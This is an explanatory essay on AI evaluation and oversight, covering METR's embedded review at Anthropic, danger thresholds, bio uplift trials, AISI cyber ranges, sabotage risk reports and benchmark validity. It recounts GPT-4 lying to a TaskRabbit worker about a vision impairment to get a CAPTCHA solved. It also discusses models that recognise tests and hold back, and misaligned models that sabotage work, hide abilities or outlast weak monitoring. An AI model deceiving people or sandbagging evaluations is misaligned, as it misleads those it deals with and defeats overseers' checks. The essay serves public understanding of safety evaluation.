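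In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could also block training that it judged too risky. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, because a company with billions in revenue can house a team of evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A law could partly address this problem by exempting small developers, as California's does with its revenue threshold.

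Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, which might allow a developer to pick an undemanding evaluator. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

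Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even if Congress passed a strict law, AI evaluators would still lack an agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, can audit a company's books because their profession has agreed on how to keep them. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable but that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She wants the evidence published so that researchers can debate it and work out standards.

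This is a strong argument against relying on a pass certificate, but a weaker one against compulsory access. Evaluators are more likely to develop good methods if they can examine the models and the companies' records, and a law could require that access before the methods are settled.

### What an outside evaluator depends on

The conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues identified matters most when a result is open to interpretation, as with the disputed breaks of Fable 5.1. An evaluator with nothing to gain from the release can settle such questions more credibly than the developer, as long as it is free to investigate what it chooses and publish what it finds.

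METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025 and published a summary. It has also run trial risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies give METR access to models and free credits for using them. After reviewing a report on one of Anthropic's models in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

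METR has been willing to criticise the companies that give it access. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a report that covered the risk of AI systems taking over AI research, and relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that the report left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work.

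Anthropic then expanded METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic added that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

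### The redacted assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

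METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal, the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

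When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration but said this was substantially uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

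That reason goes beyond commercial interest. If the redacted pages describe methods that make AI research much faster, publishing them could intensify the race that worries METR. The terms also gave METR some protection by letting it share its highest-level conclusions freely, state that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, which they can't learn from most company test reports.

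The redactions still matter, especially because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. Outside experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but here they can only decide how much they trust METR. They also have to take on trust METR's judgement in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set for itself.

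An evaluator's formal rights are a poor predictor of how much the public will learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had seen far less confidential material than the November team, which could publish a smaller share of what it saw. Any law that requires deep access will have to deal with the same trade-off between access and publication, perhaps by letting a government body or a second evaluator see the redacted parts and decide whether the redactions were justified.

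### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Its investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

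The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents in July. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained the objection further. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

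Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets in outside evaluators still has secrets to protect, and a well-meaning researcher can break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to judge whether these three did so, or whether firing them was fair.

The researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had discussed the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Sandia's red-teamers had warned that people who feel audited hold back in a similar way. Employees who saw three colleagues dismissed, one apparently over his dealings with an evaluator, have a reason to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

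## Test results begin to decide releases, 2023 to 2026

METR's founders began working with OpenAI in early 2023, when they were still a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could operate and copy itself without human help.

ARC put an early version of GPT-4 inside a program that let it run commands, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether this program could start with a little money and a rented server, then earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They broke the question into smaller tasks the program would have to complete, such as installing a language model on a new server.

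One task involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. With a researcher's help, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for the solution. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

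The lie became famous, but ARC's main finding was that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. OpenAI published that finding when it released the model in March 2023. ARC had not trained the model further for these tasks or tested the final version, which could handle longer texts. OpenAI had made no public promise about what it would do if GPT-4 succeeded.

### Danger thresholds

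Anthropic made a promise of that kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set danger thresholds, levels of capability at which Anthropic said it would add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic based its scheme on the safety levels of biological laboratories and placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would need level 3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to test for both conditions during training, after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to pause if the protections weren't ready.

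OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. The company rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking and weapons, and promised to release only those that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Since a revision in April 2025, the framework has used two thresholds. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" need them during development. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework, which adds tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

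The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical level for hacking refers to unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Careful testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

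A threshold constrains a company most when the company sets it before knowing how much money a delay would cost, but the company can usually change it later. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports a public exchange between Dario Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes, to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

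Amodei has a point, since anyone who set thresholds in 2023 was guessing about systems that didn't exist yet. But a company that keeps the right to rewrite a threshold when a model gets close to it has promised much less than one that doesn't. Amodei also named decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make them.

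### The argument from inability

Under the early frameworks, a developer usually justified a release by arguing that the model was not able to do serious harm, so nobody needed to settle whether it would. For Wren, the hypothetical chatbot, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The developer names a harm. Here, someone with no training in biology uses Wren to make a dangerous virus.
2. It chooses tasks that anyone able to cause the harm could do. It settles on written questions about problems in a virology laboratory, because an adviser who could guide a beginner through the work could presumably answer most of them.
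3. It elicits Wren's best performance on the questions.
4. It compares the score with a threshold it fixed beforehand, say 40%.
5. If the score is well below 40%, it releases Wren with ordinary safeguards. If not, it adds stronger ones or holds Wren back.

The argument is that Wren can't cause the harm, because anything that can cause the harm can do the tasks and Wren can't do them. This conclusion can be false only if one of the two premises is false.

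Weak elicitation makes the second premise false. A developer who stopped after Wren's first run, when it refused most of the questions and scored 9%, would have released it with ordinary safeguards. Proper elicitation raised the score to 48%, which is above the threshold. (A model that recognised the test and held back would cause the same error, and extra tools would not fix it.)

The first premise can fail too. There may be a way to cause the harm without the skill the questions test, or a user may already have most of the skills and need Wren for only one. So developers usually choose several sets of tasks and ask specialists which steps are hard to avoid.

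Many people could answer the virology questions but lack the laboratory skill to make a virus. Wren's 48% therefore removes the developer's reason for believing that Wren is harmless, without proving that it is dangerous.

Elicitation is also never quite finished, because users keep improving a model's performance after its release. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network and that only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, meaning software that runs a model and connects it to tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Before that, the other models' developers could have cited the ranking as evidence that their models couldn't do the task. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between the score and the threshold, and has to guess how much other people's software will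 add.

### When tests could no longer rule out harm

In 2025 developers could no longer rely on the argument from inability for biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with level 3 protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It said it could not clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions several developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such risks.

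One of Anthropic's tests was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. People using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as people using only the internet. Anthropic did not consider this proof that the model was dangerous, but the result was too close to a worrying one to rule that out.

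Written questions had also become too easy to produce the low score that step 4 of the argument requires. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

If a company adds biological safeguards that a model didn't need, it pays for filters and annoys scientists whose legitimate questions the filters block, but if it leaves out safeguards that the model did need, many people could die. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

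### 153 novices in a laboratory

A good written plan does not guarantee a result in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, while companies were adding these safeguards, a research group in Massachusetts tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work itself. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These included Opus 4 and o3, which had done well on paper.

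The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks together modelled the core work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

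Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why strong benchmark scores might not carry over to novices. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

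On this reading, the written tests of 2025 greatly exaggerated how much a model could do for a beginner. A more worrying possibility is that the AI did help, but the trial was too small to show it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed thirteen successes for a significant result at the usual 5% level. That is a success rate more than two and a half times as high, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

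There were also some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The researchers made this estimate after seeing the results, and its 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

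The trial's negative result for mid-2025 models is also poor evidence about current ones. Most of the work relied on models older than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which joined the trial only in its last weeks. The companies had newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and by December 2026 even the newest model in the trial was about sixteen months old. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer of the errors that held people back.

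The results may also reflect how well the users worked with AI. They had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. More practice might have helped, although people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Clumsy use belongs in an experiment on how much AI helps an ordinary beginner, but it is another form of weak elicitation if the aim is to rule out help to a determined person who spends months learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

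The trial is good evidence that a virology score does not measure what a novice could do in a laboratory, but not that the developers were wrong to add safeguards in 2025. They acted because they could not rule out meaningful help, and the trial could not rule it out either, since its estimate ranged from harm to a 2.6-fold benefit. It also came too late to inform their decisions. The laboratory work took eight weeks and the results another six months, and by then the models had been public for most of a year.

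### The hardest simulated network

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because the model can do the whole job on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

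In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, and more computing time might have improved its results. An attacker can try again after failing, so the average score is the wrong measure for a danger threshold. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 97% of the time.

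The experts who built The Last Ones planted a series of weaknesses for the attacker to find. AISI's next ranges were harder, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says it imitates the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it with an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

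On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had twelve runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the model's true success rate were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

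Irregular, an outside security company, had earlier reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both findings can be right. The time allowed may also matter. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs at AISI took 42.6 hours or more, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

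AISI's result is limited as evidence about real attacks, mainly because AISI switched off the models' safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where the safeguards are on. The network also had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, though its computers had automatic protection. One Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

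An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems directly, when they were supposed to break into the outer ones first, so the result does not cleanly demonstrate an attack from start to finish. Zorz adds that the network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, while most organisations now depend on the cloud. A real company might be harder to attack because somebody is watching, or easier because it has old software and careless staff.

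AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Even with these conditions, the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a well-designed network that contains no planted weaknesses. One success might have been luck, but twelve are much harder to dismiss, and the setup error cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

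OpenAI had first taken that step on weaker evidence. While the first Astra model was still in development, OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, as companies had said about biology the year before. It could no longer justify the release by arguing that the model lacked the capability, so it had to rely on safeguards. For instance, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

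### METR reviews Anthropic's case

Safeguards of this sort are aimed at people who misuse a model. They help less if the model itself is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A badly misaligned model might sabotage its developer's work or hide what it can do. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted that Anthropic's policy had until then mainly addressed misuse by people. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

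This risk begins before release. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July, when only the company itself was using the most capable one. METR (2026) has argued for periodic assessments of a whole company instead of assessments tied to each public release. OpenAI has moved partly in that direction by requiring new models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them internally.

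In the August report, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, which makes ordinary capability tests believable. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop most of the harm from milder kinds. If a model did have such severe misalignment and it went unnoticed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

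Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

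METR's agreement therefore relied on limits in the models' abilities, much as ARC's finding about GPT-4 had in 2023. Evaluators can check for such limits by giving a model hard tasks and seeing where it fails, but nobody has a comparable way to check its aims. However, these limits shrink as models improve. METR noted in its November review that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. By the time METR's October review appeared, the models it covered were three months old, and Anthropic had since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

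## Researchers examine what a score or a clean result proves, 2021 to 2026

A danger threshold on a virology test is useful only if the test measures the skill that would make a model dangerous. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. They need the concept because nobody can directly observe things such as personality, and the same is true of "reasoning" or "safety" in a language model.

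### A museum of everything

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues used the idea to criticise AI's best-known benchmarks. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to display everything in the world. The rooms follow no plan, with one for carrots and another for things you find on a wall. A door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

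Raji and her colleagues thought benchmarks of general ability had the same fault. ImageNet and GLUE were finite collections that particular people had put together, largely from what they could easily get. Yet one of ImageNet's creators described it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and GLUE's builders presented their nine tasks as a test of general language understanding. A real test of understanding would need a theory of what understanding is, and tasks chosen to fit that theory.

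DARPA's early speech tests had avoided this problem because their aim was narrower. A benchmark for transcribing speech only has to resemble the speech that users want transcribed. The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for such purposes. It also repeats a complaint from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff that many machine-learning researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

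A defender of GLUE could reply that even a haphazard collection may measure something real, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. That would be odd if each benchmark measured only its own peculiarities. To settle this, researchers would have to study how people build benchmarks and how the scores relate to each other.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, searched for those about benchmarks and language models, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and selected the 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded the property the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring rule, and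 what its builders concluded.

Nearly every paper had a weakness. About a fifth never defined the property being tested, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from readily available material, which can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

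Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark builders:

- Define the property and say what the definition leaves out.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors that models make.
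- Give reasons for thinking that the benchmark measures the property.

Only 53.4% of the papers had done the last of these. The other benchmarks may still be valid, since a test can measure the right thing even if nobody has argued that it does. The review left out tests that companies don't publish at conferences, including many they use to decide whether to release a model. Usually only one expert coded each paper, and when two did, they agreed only moderately.

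### The ability behind the scores

Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to quantify how scores relate to abilities. His master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from methods that psychologists use on people. If scores in algebra, geometry and logic rise and fall together across many test-takers, a statistician can explain the pattern by assuming one hidden ability that affects all three, plus some error in each test.

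This method works badly for language models because larger models do better at almost everything, so the strongest hidden ability it finds mostly reflects the model's size. Computer scientists had instead predicted scores from size, but they ignored measurement error and so treated the effects of a faulty answer key as part of the ability.

Kearns combined the two methods. In his statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, its abilities influence its scores, and each score also contains error. He fitted the statistical model to results from a public leaderboard. It gave a simpler explanation of the scores than the psychologists' method and removed the hidden "ability" that was really size. It also predicted scores more accurately than the computer scientists' method on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

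So a haphazard collection of benchmarks can contain usable information about something more general, as GLUE's defender would hope, but researchers must still use judgement to decide what to call it. Combining many benchmarks cancels only the errors that differ between them. If a model has seen the answers to all of them, its scores will rise together, and researchers analysing those scores may mistake the rise for ability.

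### Questions the model has seen before

That last problem is contamination. Wren, the hypothetical chatbot, solved 82% of 500 programming problems. Suppose 20% of the problems had leaked into its training data and it solved all of those from memory. It would then have solved 77.5% of the others, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.82. If 40% had leaked, its score on the rest would be only 70%, below the 71% of the company's previous model.

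Developers rarely know how many test questions have leaked into their training data, so testers check whether scores drop on new questions. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Other researchers have shifted scores substantially just by changing the names in arithmetic problems. Benchmark builders can keep some questions secret or write programs that generate new ones. They can also put a distinctive string of characters in their files, so that developers who search for it can remove those files from training data.

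Secrecy doesn't prevent a slower kind of contamination that involves no leak. Developers keep the methods that raise their score on a well-known benchmark and drop the others. After a few years, the remaining methods suit that benchmark especially well, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

Contamination is less worrying in a test of dangerous knowledge because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The developer may then add safeguards the model did not need, which is a less serious mistake than leaving out safeguards it did need.

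### Tests that models outgrow

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

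The result is strong evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do in mathematics. But however much better the next model is, it can score at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so the tier can no longer rank the best models or show how fast they are improving. Saturation is a bigger problem for danger thresholds, because the argument from inability needs a new, harder test each time models catch up with the current one.

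METR tries to get around saturation by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

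1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. With *h* = 2 and *b* = 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. People often misread the figure. A model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours, and anyone who gave it 12-hour jobs should expect it to fail at about half of them.

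In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

The full title of their report adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR keeps running out of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. By March, few tasks in the new collection were still hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, at about 12 hours,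 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating that length requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Adding long tasks also requires a lot of expert time. Having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, also wonders whether the idea still makes sense for very long tasks. Most month-long software projects can be split into pieces for different people, just as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred short tasks. A model that could reliably do 80-hour pieces might complete a project of any size if other copies of it divided the work well. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would take.

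*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allows in several ways for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changes by more than 10%. A systematic error of a plausible size could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But if METR overestimates all the human times by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate stays the same.

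It is less clear how the horizons apply to ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can decide whether a design is useful, so METR needs people to mark such tasks, which is slow and subjective.

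Tasks that a program can mark are also the easiest to train on, because developers can automatically reward a model for each right answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. A benchmark made up of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate progress in other areas. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies measured something different from METR. But even a much smaller gap would be a reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job one could hand to a model at work.

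### The error bar on a score

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80%. On another 200 questions of the same kind it would probably score slightly differently. The size of this variation, the standard error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. In about 95% of cases a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate, which here means 5.5 points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the error bar would take 800 questions, because the number of questions is under a square root.

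If a second model gets 150 of the same 200 questions right, or 75%, the first model may still be better, though many readers would call it a tie because the error bars overlap. Both models faced the same questions, so the comparison depends on the ones that only one model got right. If the first model alone got 12 right and the second alone got 2 right, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time. If the split was 30 to 20, chance would do so about 20% of the time, and the lead would mean very little. Both splits are consistent with scores of 80% and 75%, so a report that gives only the scores leaves out the split that a reader needs to compare the models.

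Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even a correctly calculated error bar covers only the random variation in which questions were chosen. It doesn't account for leaked answers, a faulty marking program or questions that don't represent the task. Adding more questions of the same sort would shrink the error bar without reducing those errors.

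### No failures in 300 trials

The formula for the error bar wrongly gives an error of zero when a test finds no failures, even though a few hundred clean trials don't prove that the system is perfect. Statisticians instead use a calculation known as the rule of three in this case.

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

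(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

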